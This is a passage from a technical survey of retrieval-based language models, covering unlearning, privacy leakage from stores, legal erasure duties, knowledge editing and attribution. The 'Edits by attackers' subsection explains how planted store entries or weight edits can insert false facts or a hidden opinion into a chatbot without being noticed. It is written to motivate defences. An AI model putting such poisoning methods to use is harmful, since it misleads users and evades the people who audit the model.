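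### What else may depend on the example

The largest part of θ is the encoder, which may have been trained on the deleted example. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, tried to limit this problem with an image classifier called MUNKEY. It stores an entry for each training image. Each entry has a key, computed by a fixed encoder, and a vector, which is adjusted during training to hold details of that image. To classify a new image, a second network processes it once with each neighbour's vector, and the system averages the results. Forgetting an image means deleting its entry, which takes practically no time. The other methods they tested on CIFAR-10 took 106 to 1,941 seconds.

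However, MUNKEY's second network trains on the same images, so Laguna and colleagues call the method approximate. They tested it with membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. When they removed the store and attacked the network alone, the attack did little better than chance, though a stronger one might succeed. Accuracy on deleted images is a poor test of deletion. They found that a MUNKEY model retrained without a tenth of the images still classified 92% of those images correctly, because they resembled the ones that remained.

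The search index also depends on the data, so a deleted example can still affect predictions if the index isn't rebuilt. Suppose the fruit store has two clusters, one with the 60 g plum and one with the other four fruits. The cluster centres are at 60 g and 155 g, and the search looks only in the cluster with the closer centre. Someone deletes the 140 g plum but keeps the old centres. A new fruit weighing 109 g is 49 g from the lighter centre and 46 g from the heavier one, so the search looks in the heavier cluster, finds the 150 g apple and predicts apple. In an index built without the 140 g plum, the heavier centre would be at 160 g, 51 g from the new fruit, so the search would look in the lighter cluster and predict plum.

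Compression has the same weakness, because the typical patterns that replace parts of each embedding depend on all the embeddings. One entry among millions barely moves a cluster centre or a pattern and will rarely change a prediction, but exact unlearning allows no difference at all. Bourtoule and colleagues mention a method for deleting points from clusters efficiently, but doubt that it extends to every kind of model.

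Many databases use a graph called HNSW instead of clusters. Each entry has links to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows the links towards the query. Adding an entry changes the links around it. According to *Ghost Echoes* (2026), removing the entry later does not generally restore the links that would have existed without it, so a search may return different neighbours than if the entry had never been added.

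Deleted data sometimes remain on the disk. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes how databases commonly mark an entry as deleted and skip it in later searches, but leave its embedding in the index file. ChromaDB, for example, updates a separate table and leaves the file unchanged. Anyone who obtains the file may be able to reconstruct the text with a program that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the stored one and improves the guess step by step. *ANNLib* (2026), a toolkit for building search indexes, is more thorough. It first marks entries as deleted, and a later clean-up removes them and recomputes the nearby links in the index's graph. This avoids rebuilding the whole graph, but the repaired graph is not guaranteed to match a newly built one.

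Operators can avoid these problems by rebuilding the index from the remaining embeddings, which takes about two hours for the original kNN-LM. If the store is small, they can also do without an index and compare each query with every entry.

Copies make deletion harder. If someone deletes a news report from a store of web pages, the search will still find the same report on other sites. This satisfies the formal definition when x is a single page, because a model built without that page would still have the others, but the person who asked for the deletion will probably consider it a failure. A program can easily find identical copies, but is much more likely to miss paraphrases and translations.

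Deleting an example from a store does not remove its influence on things already derived from the store. A summary of a deleted document can still contain its information. *MLP Memory* trains a network to imitate a store, and deleting an entry from the store does not change the network. Even OLIFANT, which has no neural network, calculates the importance of each position in a context from all its stored examples, including any that are later deleted. Deleting everything that depends on an example requires a record of what was derived from it.

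### SILO: keeping restricted text out of the weights

The surest way to keep data that may need to be deleted out of the weights is not to train on it. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained only on text that carries little legal risk, such as old books, court decisions and openly licensed software. The researchers put copyrighted or private text in a store that the model uses only when making predictions. They collected 228 billion tokens of low-risk text and ran their main tests on a network with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 100 billion of those tokens.

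The researchers compared SILO with Pythia, a network of similar size trained on the Pile, which contains many copyrighted texts. The store worked as in a kNN-LM. For each kind of test text, they built a separate store of up to a billion tokens of the same kind. The table gives perplexities.

| Test text | SILO without a store | SILO with a store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
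| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, but results varied widely. SILO did much better than Pythia on news and clinical notes, while on books the store closed only 28% of the gap. The stores also matched the test texts closely, so one general store might help less. Putting retrieved passages into the network's input instead of mixing in a neighbour vote closed only 27% of the average gap. The neighbour vote also raised average accuracy on ten text classification tasks from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%.

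The removal experiment tested SILO on one Harry Potter book at a time, with a store of other books that either included the remaining six in the series or left them out.

| Model | Average perplexity on the seven books |
|---|---|
| SILO without a store | 17.4 |
| SILO, store without any Harry Potter books | 16.5 |
| SILO, store with the other six books | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Leaving out the six novels removed about four fifths of the store's benefit. The test book was never in the store, so the experiment shows how much the rest of a series helps to predict one volume, not whether a model can still reproduce a book after someone deletes it. SILO's design protects against such reproduction because its weights were never trained on the novels. This protection depends on how the training text is selected, since an openly licensed article could contain long quotations from a novel, and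 the weights would then be trained on them.

### Facts that survive in neighbouring entries

Unlike SILO, limited memory language models (LMLMs) do train on the text that fills their store. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked what remains after deletion, one fact at a time. They used the original LMLM with 382 million weights and asked each question under three conditions:

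- The store was complete.
- The researchers had deleted the fact, including any entries that stated it under other names, but the model could still search.
- They had deleted the fact and switched off the search.

If the model answers correctly without searching the store, the answer must come from its weights, unless it was a lucky guess. If the model is right only when it can search, the answer comes from the entries left in the store.

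The audit covered 12,228 deletions, each pairing a fact with one of six ways of asking about it. Some facts came from the LMLM's own store, and the others from twelve small stores about countries, politicians and sports, which Raeesi and Roed built to make deletion difficult in different ways. With the search off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. With the search on, the result depended on the store.

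| Store | Right before deletion | Right after deletion, with search |
|---|---|---|
| The LMLM's own store | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stated once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stated only under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other entries with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

One deleted entry was "United States – Capital – Washington, D.C." When the model then looked up the capital, the search returned the most similar entry left, "Government of United States – Seat of Government – Washington, D.C.", so the model still answered "Washington, D.C." In another store, the most similar entry left was "United States – Largest City – New York City", so the model gave a plausible but wrong answer, "New York City".

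The percentages after deletion are low partly because the model often failed even with a complete store. In the worst case, it was right about 33% of the time before deletion and 13.6% after, so it kept roughly two fifths of its right answers. The search settings may have made the results worse, because the program returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query, whereas an LMLM's search can return "unknown". The custom stores also held only 100 to 240 facts each, and the LMLM's own store of 54.6 million entries gave the best result.

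The surviving answer about Washington is consistent with exact unlearning, because a model built without the entry on the capital would still have the entry on the seat of government and would give the same answer. Removing a fact, rather than a single example, requires finding every entry that implies it. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting all entries whose embeddings lie within a certain distance of the deleted one. This would catch more paraphrases, but it could remove true statements about something else, such as the largest city. They also suggest storing each fact once and having its other versions point to that record, so that one deletion removes them all.

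### Removing data from weights

When the data are stored in the weights, the simplest exact method is to retrain the network without the deleted example. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation this takes with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. They divide the data into parts, called shards, and train a separate network on each, with no exchange of information between the networks. The networks vote on each prediction. Deleting an example affects only the network trained on its shard.

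They also divide each shard into R slices. A network trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the program saves its weights before adding each slice. After a deletion, it can go back to the last weights saved before the example arrived. Suppose the stages run for equal numbers of passes through their data. The whole process then takes an amount of work proportional to 1 + 2 + … + R, while repeating only the last stage takes R. If the deleted example was in the last slice, slicing saves a factor of (R + 1)/2, and together with the shards the best case is

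$$S\cdot\frac{R+1}{2}.$$

With 20 shards and 50 slices, this comes to 510. The actual savings were far smaller, because a batch of requests affects several shards and often hits early slices. For eight deletions from a set of shopping records, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each network had too few examples of each category. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA's guarantee does not cover that other data.

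Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training another model to weight each network's vote. This model improved accuracy only modestly and would itself have needed retraining after some deletions. A plain neighbour store needs no retraining, as if each example were its own shard.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the finished network, for example by training it to give the unwanted text a low probability. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it can often damage related knowledge or hide information without removing it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, investigated why memorised text is so hard to remove. They trained a network on 100 short stories repeated 128 times, among thousands of other stories that appeared once. In another version, they added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two methods to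 find the neurons, or single computing units, responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off. One method removed the random strings effectively, but both had trouble with ordinary stories. A network apparently memorises natural text with largely the same neurons that it uses for language in general, so removing the text also harms its ability to use language.

Their alternative, MemSinks, reserves some neurons, called sinks, for memorised text during training. Most neurons are shared, meaning they are active for every text, while a text's identification number determines which sinks are active for it. The network learns a text's peculiarities each time the text appears, but training on other texts tends to overwrite them in the shared neurons. The sinks active for that text are switched off most of the time, so they suffer less interference and the memorised details build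 up there. General patterns stay in the shared neurons because they keep recurring. After training, the researchers switch off the sinks.

In networks with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, without worsening predictions of new text. Much memorisation remained, so the method falls well short of exact unlearning. It also needs to recognise repetitions of the same text. Giving 10% of the repetitions a wrong number did little harm, but at 50% the separation largely failed.

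MemSinks could not remove one chosen source, a limitation its developers addressed the next year. An existing option was to give each source its own part of the network. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner trains a separate module on its own text, starting from a shared network with 7 billion weights. Deleting a module removes that owner's data. The full model has 37 billion weights for eight data sets, so this approach cannot cover millions of sources.

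Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of sinks. Each layer of their network, NULLs, has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and every article uses 100 of the sinks. To forget an article, the system stops using that article's combination. The network then mostly lost the facts that appeared only in that article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, and the results closely matched those of a network retrained without the article. Some facts from the deleted article survived in both networks because other articles made them easy to infer. Two approximate methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed facts found only in the article.

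They also tested whether forgotten text would come back. After approximate unlearning of the Harry Potter books, fewer than ten training steps on a sample from the books undid the removal. NULLs relearned the books about as slowly as a network that had never trained on them. Earlier work they cite found that even quantization, which stores weights with less precision to save space, can bring back supposedly forgotten information.

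NULLs comes close to retraining in these tests but is not exact. With 100 sinks out of 8,000, two articles share 1.25 sinks per layer on average, so other articles' sinks also carry traces of a deleted one. Leaving the deleted article's combination of sinks unused also keeps its information in the weights, much as marking an embedding as deleted leaves it on disk. Setting the sinks to zero would remove the information permanently, but about 75,000 articles share each sink. Developers have to define the sources before training, and handling a deletion request that does not match one of them is an unsolved problem. The experiments used networks with about a billion weights and did not test how further training into an assistant affects the separation.

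In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter separation for systems that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. One set of weights trains only on people whose data may stay, and an additional set trains on everyone. Switching off the additional set leaves a network that never trained on the deleted people. This works only if the developers know before training whose data they will have to delete. Chen and colleagues also point out that data can affect a network outside its training updates, because some networks keep running averages of the values that pass through them. These averages absorb information from every image unless the developers freeze them.

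Performance is also a poor test of deletion in recognition systems. In one example, a network retrained without a certain person's pictures still ranked another picture of that person first 96.8% of the time, because it had learned to compare people in general.

### What a store can reveal before deletion

Data that can be deleted from a store can still leak before they are deleted. Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023), using about 500,000 emails from employees of Enron, a US energy company. They used the emails to train the smallest GPT-2 further, to fill a kNN-LM's store, or to do both. They then attacked the models by sending them text and reading their predictions, without access to the store or weights.

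In one attack, researchers gave the model phrases that often come before a phone number, email address or web address, and counted how many real ones it produced. In the other, they tried to recover whole passages, and counted a text as recovered if it overlapped closely enough with a real email.

| Where the emails were | Perplexity on new emails | Personal details recovered | Passages recovered |
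|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights only | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Store only | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Weights and store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

The store alone revealed more personal details than the weights alone, but fewer whole passages. The differences are modest, so the experiment gives only limited support to the claim that stores leak more. It does clearly show that moving private text from the weights to a store does not protect it, because a kNN-LM copies next words directly from the store's entries. Giving the store more weight lowered perplexity but revealed more details. Using more neighbours lowered perplexity and revealed fewer details, since each private entry then counted for less.

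Personal details with a recognisable form are fairly easy to protect. Huang and colleagues replaced phone numbers and addresses in the emails with random public ones, both in the store and in the text for further training. The attack then recovered none of the originals, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. The network that reads the user's input had to be trained on the cleaned text. When only the network that produced the store's keys was trained on it, the attack still recovered between 16 and 23 details, because the other network had memorised them.

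Whole passages were much harder to protect, since sensitive parts are hard to identify automatically. Replacing the emails in the store with Wikipedia text reduced the recovered passages only from 656 to 561, because the weights still held many of them, and raised perplexity to 21.46. Further training with differential privacy reduced the number only to 540. Using the original GPT-2 to encode the Wikipedia store and read the input reduced the number to zero, but that model made no use of the emails, and its perplexity was 33.60. The lowest number among the set-ups that still used the emails was 54, when a network trained on the emails encoded the Wikipedia store and the original GPT-2 read the input. Its perplexity of 31.57 was still worse than that of GPT-2 without a store, which revealed nothing. Deleting an email later prevents further leaks from the store but does not remove copies an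 attacker has already made.

### What the law asks

Article 17(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. There are exceptions, such as for freedom of expression. Article 5(1)(e) also limits how long organisations may keep data that identify people. California's Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to deletion. These laws do not mention exact unlearning or specify how to erase data from a trained model.

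They apply fairly directly to a store, because an entry about a person is a record like any other. Hiding the entry from searches is hard to defend as erasure if the data are still on disk. As *Ghost Vectors* points out, a company could truthfully report that its database returns no record for a person while that person's embedding remains in the index file.

For a model's weights, regulators first have to decide whether they contain personal data, which is a separate question from whether they contain copies under copyright law. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that the weights of a language model do not store personal data. On this view, people can demand erasure from a system's inputs and outputs but not from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was stricter in its Opinion 28/2024 that December.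 It told regulators to judge each model separately, and to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant. If a company developed a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the company to erase the training data or even the whole model.

The US Federal Trade Commission had already required something similar in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The company had kept photos from closed accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. It had to delete the photos from the closed accounts, the face embeddings of users who had not given express consent, and the face recognition models it had built with users' photos.

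## Correcting a model by editing its store

A correction requires more than a deletion, because the model has to give a new answer in place of the old one. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer changes. If someone tells a model that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister, it should give the new answer however a user phrases the question. It should also recognize what follows from the edit, for instance that "Theresa May is the UK PM" is now false. Its answers to inputs outside the scope should stay the same, even if those inputs sound similar to ones inside it.

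### Rewriting the weights

The best-known methods for editing weights are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023). Both change the feed-forward stage of a Transformer, where one weight matrix W turns a list of numbers, the key k, into another list, the value Wk. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, set out the procedure for a fact such as who is president of the United States:

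1. A program runs the prompt "The president of the United States is" and records the key at the last token of the subject, "States".
2. It searches for a value v that makes the network produce the new answer.
3. It changes W so that k now leads to v, while a collection of existing keys still leads to nearly the same values as before.

ROME requires the new value to be exact. MEMIT can make many edits at once and accepts a compromise. It looks for the change Δ that minimises

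$$\alpha\,\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K-V\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert^2,$$

where K and V hold the new keys and values, $K_0$ and $V_0$ the existing ones, and α and β set the balance between them.

A small example shows why such edits interfere with each other. Suppose W is the pair (2, 0), so the key (1, 0) gives the value 2 and the key (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2. To make the second key give 5 without changing the first key's value, we change W to (2, 4.75). But the key (0, 1), which used to give 0, now gives 4.75. With two numbers per key, W can store only two independent facts exactly. Real matrices have thousands of dimensions and can hold many more edits, but their capacity is also limited.

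### SERAC

Mitchell and colleagues' own system, SERAC, leaves the model's weights alone and adds three parts. The edit memory is a list of edits in plain text. The scope classifier g estimates the probability that a question x falls within the scope of a stored edit z. The counterfactual model h is a separate language model that reads the question together with one edit and answers as if the edit were true. If f is the original model and z* the edit with the highest probability, the answer is

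$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}h(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers made ten edits at a time to T5-large, a question-answering network with 770 million weights. SERAC correctly answered 98.6% of the questions within the edits' scope and changed 0.9% of the answers outside it. MEND, which trains a network to predict suitable changes to the weights, got 82.3% right and changed 18.7% of the other answers. On a harder set of questions, which included consequences of the edits and near misses, SERAC scored 91.3% and the next best method 51.5%. The order of the edits doesn't matter, because SERAC adds each one to the list.

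Most of SERAC's mistakes come from the classifier. On the harder questions within an edit's scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the counterfactual model. The standard classifier compares embeddings, which may barely distinguish a report of 105,000 coronavirus deaths from one of 111,000. A slower classifier that reads the edit and the question together raised success on the harder set from 92.1% to 98.3%. The counterfactual model may also be much smaller than the model it overrides, in which case a weaker network answers the questions within an edit's scope. The edit memory grows without limit, though each edit takes only about 3 KB.

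### GRACE and WISE

GRACE, described in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), adds a small store to one layer of the network and needs no separate language model. Each entry in the store has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the network's embedding of a question it got wrong. The value is a vector trained so that the network gives the corrected answer when the vector replaces the layer's usual output. At each prediction, GRACE finds the key closest to the current embedding and uses that entry's value if the distance is within its radius. Otherwise the network runs as usual.

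The radius determines how far an edit reaches. Suppose each new edit starts with a radius of 3, and two edits with different answers have keys 4 apart. Their regions would overlap, so GRACE cuts both radii to 2. A rephrasing 2.5 from the first key, on the side away from the second, then gets the old answer instead of the corrected one. If two nearby edits have the same answer, GRACE instead widens the existing entry. In one test, 1,000 corrections to a small T5 model needed 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Correcting 1,392 sentences in made-up biographies took 1,341 keys, because nearly every sentence was different.

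Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that GRACE rarely recognises a rephrased question. Their alternative, *WISE*, copies one weight matrix of the network and makes all edits in the copy. When a question arrives, WISE measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's. Training makes this difference large for edited questions and small for others, so WISE uses the copy when the difference exceeds a threshold. To reduce conflicts between edits, it divides them into groups, trains each group on a random selection of the copy's weights and merges the results. The edits end up mixed together in the copy's weights, so users cannot read or remove a single edit as they can with GRACE.

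Wang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 and measured three scores between 0 and 1.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

After a single edit, ROME and MEMIT had scored at least 0.80 on all three.

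The usual way of testing edits makes them look better than they are. While the edited model writes its answer, the test feeds it the correct earlier tokens, even if the model got them wrong, and cuts the answer off at the correct length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the models write freely and had a language model judge the answers. Average success for single edits to Llama-2 was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual conditions. ROME scored 58.5%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. GRACE and WISE scored low mainly because their models often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. After 1,000 successive edits, average success across the methods was about 10%.

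### Thousands of edits in a row

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing on changes to real-world facts. They collected about 506,000 questions and answers from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE did not collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model.

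A simple store did far better. The researchers saved every update as a question with its answer, and gave the model the two entries most similar to each new question. Across five models with seven or eight billion weights, average accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions and 78.6% on rephrasings. Answering took at most twice as long. But accuracy on rephrased questions about older updates fell as the store grew, because more irrelevant entries competed with the right one.

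Weight editing has since improved a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, still fail after about 2,000 successive edits, although a model can take 10,000 edits if MEMIT makes them all at once. Their solution is to make successive edits add up to exactly the same change. If $r_i=v_i-W_0k_i$ is the correction that edit i needs, the best change after t edits is

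$$\Delta_t=B_tA_t^{-1},\qquad A_t=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^{\top}+\beta K_0K_0^{\top},\qquad B_t=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_ik_i^{\top}.$$

Both A and B are running totals, so each new edit only adds a term to each. Liu and colleagues proved that the size of the edited weights then stays below a fixed limit. The limit instead grows in proportion to the number of earlier edits for methods that ignore them, such as MEMIT, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect them, such as AlphaEdit. The sequence of edits matches a single large edit exactly only if each layer's edits are independent of the other layers'.

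After the new method made 10,000 successive edits to Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, the model still gave 91.3% of the edited answers on the CounterFact test set. However, the edits carried over to only 49.0% of rephrasings. The model kept its original output on just 8.8% of unrelated prompts, and this figure had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Scores on general language tests fell by no more than three points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, so such tests can miss a lot of local damage.

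*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scaled weight editing to 2 million edits. It calculates each change in one step from the network's internal state and the direction in which training would move that state, and it keeps rescaling both as the network changes. Depending on the model, it produced the edited answer for 81–83% of the edited questions and 76–79% of rephrasings. The researchers tested general abilities only up to 20,000 edits and found almost no loss. On about 500,000 updates from Thede and colleagues' collection, UltraEdit with Llama-3 scored 69% on the edited questions and 64% on rephrasings. The comparison with the store is rough because the store's higher scores are averages that include other models, but weight editing seems to have narrowed the gap without closing it.

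How many edits a model can take also depends on their form. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), a method called MOSE preserved general abilities through thousands of edits, each a short fact or concept. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits made of longer free text. A model edited with MOSE lost nearly all accuracy on three general language tests by 500 edits, and models edited with two other methods did so by 100. ManiEdit's own method kept accuracy within one or two percentage points of the unedited model's. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such collapses to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices that repeated edits disturb. Protecting those directions helped models withstand up to 20,000 edits.

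### When the network outvotes the store

A new entry takes effect at once, but it doesn't always change the answer. In a kNN-LM, the mixing formula limits what an edit to the store can do. Suppose the network gives the old answer a probability of 0.90, and λ, the store's share of the mixture, is 0.25. Even if someone edits the store so that every neighbour predicts the new answer, the old answer keeps 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. The new answer gets 0.25 from the store and at most 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 from the network, for a total of at most 0.325, so no edit to the store can make this model prefer it.

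More generally, let $p_{old}$ and $p_{new}$ be the network's probabilities for the two answers, and $s_{old}$ and $s_{new}$ the store's. The new answer wins only if

$$\lambda\,(s_{new}-s_{old})>(1-\lambda)\,(p_{old}-p_{new}).$$

The difference on the left is at most 1, so the new answer can overtake the old one only if the network's probability for the old answer exceeds its probability for the new one by less than λ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.25, this limit is one third. If the network gives the old answer 0.90 and the new one 0.10, λ must be above 0.44. A λ above 0.5 can overcome any gap, but a high λ also gives more weight to unhelpful neighbours.

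SERAC avoids this problem because its classifier in effect sets λ to 1 for questions within an edit's scope and to 0 for all others. GRACE and WISE also switch completely between the edit and the original network. These systems can overturn any answer, but when they misjudge an edit's scope, they either apply the edit fully where it doesn't belong or ignore it where it does.

### Models that read what they retrieve

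A model that receives retrieved text as part of its input has no fixed λ, so its training determines whether it follows the text or its weights. Mitchell and colleagues measured this by removing SERAC's counterfactual model and giving the relevant edit to the original T5-large instead. Success fell from 98.6% to 48.7%, and on the harder questions from 91.3% to 27.8%. The edits and the classifier were unchanged, so the drop came from using a network that had not learned to rely on such text.

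The larger models that Thede and colleagues tested had no such trouble when an entry closely matched the question. But on average the models could not answer 82% of these questions beforehand, so their weights often held no strong competing answer. Models that learn to look things up during training, such as Co-LMLM and QueryLM, also tend to follow the information they retrieve, whether it is true or false.

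### Carrying an edit over to its consequences

Many consequences of an edit involve a second fact. If an edit changes Ada's employer from Acme in Leeds to Birch in York, the city where she works should change too. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE does not make such updates. Changing its answer about the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID would leave its answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

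The simple store of Thede and colleagues also failed on questions that combined two updated facts, with accuracy staying close to that of the unedited models. The search found both facts in only 10% of cases, probably because the question doesn't name the link between them, such as Ada's new employer. Even with both facts, the models had trouble combining them. Weight editing has not solved this either. After 17,000 edits with UltraEdit, accuracy on such questions was between 29% and 36%, depending on the model.

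*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) tested which designs let an edit carry over. The study used an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, in which every fact has the form "Ada – employer – Acme". Niu compared four small networks that differed in two ways. Some ran through their layers once, while others looped through the same few layers four times. Some also had a shared memory, which they read three times for each answer.

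Niu found the weights in each network that produced a chosen fact and changed them until the network gave a new answer when asked about that fact directly. Niu then asked two-step questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit, and counted how often its answers matched those the edited fact implied. The table gives the range over five training runs of each network.

| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
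|---|---|---|
| Layers run once | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Layers run in a loop | 0.04–0.30 | 0.78–0.92 |

Every run with a memory did better than every run without one. In the looped network with a memory, an edit carries over because the first pass finds Ada's employer and the second uses the same memory to find that employer's city. When Niu changed the entry for Ada's employer to Birch, the second pass looked up Birch and found York. Ordinary networks apparently learn many two-step answers separately, so changing one fact leaves those answers unchanged.

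The memory in this study is a learned lookup table rather than a store of examples. It consists of 128 small networks, called experts, and an edit changes one row of numbers in one of them. Unrelated facts rarely changed after an edit, but facts handled by the same expert changed in 5% to 50% of cases, depending on how similar they were to the edited one. Niu makes no claim about retrieval-augmented systems or ordinary language, both of which are much more complex than the study's artificial world with its fixed set of relations. Still, the result suggests one reason why Thede and colleagues' store failed on two-step questions. Their system searched once, using only the question, while Niu's networks read the memory again after finding the first fact.

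Another approach is to teach the model a fact's consequences along with the fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds each new fact in a story and trains the model to reason with the fact. Over five successive batches of edits, performance on earlier batches fell only modestly. This method requires further training, so it is slower than writing an entry to a store.

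### Edits by attackers

None of these methods checks whether an edit is true. CounterFact consists of deliberately false statements, and Liu and colleagues' method kept 91.3% of its edits. Someone with access to the weights can therefore plant thousands of falsehoods while barely changing the model's general test scores.

A store makes this even easier, because an attacker only has to add an entry. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' tests, each edit was a single line naming a topic and a positive or negative attitude. One such line turned a small chatbot from an opponent of vaccines into a supporter, and a line with the opposite attitude would work the same way. Over the whole test, SERAC's edits had a success score of 0.991 and left the chatbot's responses on other topics unchanged, so checking it on those topics would not reveal a planted opinion.

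How many false entries an attacker needs depends on how the system combines them. SERAC uses only the most relevant edit, so one false edit is enough if the classifier ranks it above the true edit. A kNN-LM can also give nearly all of the store's vote to one neighbour, as in the rugby example. In an image store that uses rank voting with 100 neighbours, the closest image gets only about 9% of the vote, and an attacker would have to fill the 14 closest places to be certain of a majority.

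Limiting the influence of each entry is therefore one defence, but it also weakens honest corrections. With λ = 0.25, neither an attacker nor the store's owner can overturn an answer that the network prefers by a probability margin of more than one third, even by controlling every neighbour. Systems that follow a single entry completely have to restrict who can write to the store instead.

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes such controls. Every change would have to pass a check before entering the system, reach users in stages and leave a record for auditors. Operators would monitor the results and be able to reverse the change. Reversal is easiest when the edits are separate from the model. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that people can detach GRACE's store, inspect which inputs each entry affects and remove a bad edit, after which the network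 runs on its original weights again. A harmful change made directly to the weights is much harder to trace.

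## Explaining a prediction by the examples behind it

To correct a wrong answer, the owner of a store first has to find the entries that produced it. If the model combines its neighbours by a fixed formula, the owner can measure an entry's effect exactly by leaving it out and repeating the calculation. But this only measures the effects of entries in the store, and the owner learns much less from it when a network reads the retrieved text and writes the answer.

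### Leaving out one neighbour

In the earlier kNN-LM example, the neighbours of "The capital of France is" were Paris at distances 1 and 2 and Lyon at distance 3. Suppose the next entry in the store is another Lyon, at distance 4. If we delete the closest Paris, this entry becomes the third neighbour, and the store's probability for Paris falls from 0.91 to

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}}=\frac{0.135}{0.135+0.050+0.018}\approx 0.67.$$

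The network's own probability stays at 0.40, so the final probability falls from 0.53 to 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.40 ≈ 0.47. We can repeat this calculation for each neighbour.

| Deleted entry | Store's probability for Paris | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Paris at distance 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Paris at distance 2 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Lyon at distance 3 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

This is a leave-one-out calculation. It requires no retraining or estimates, and it identifies the examples that count against a prediction, such as the Lyon entry at distance 3. The figures are exact if the search compares the query with every entry, but they don't include the effect of the network's own training on the same text, which may also have contributed to its 0.40.

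The effects of single deletions also don't add up to the effect of deleting the entries together. Deleting one Paris entry lowers the store's probability for Paris by 0.24 and deleting the other lowers it by 0.07, a total of 0.31. But deleting both lowers it by the full 0.91, unless the next entry in the store is also Paris. Each entry partly makes up for the loss of the other. In a store with hundreds of near-copies of a sentence, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, even if together they determine the answer.

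### What the neighbours leave unexplained

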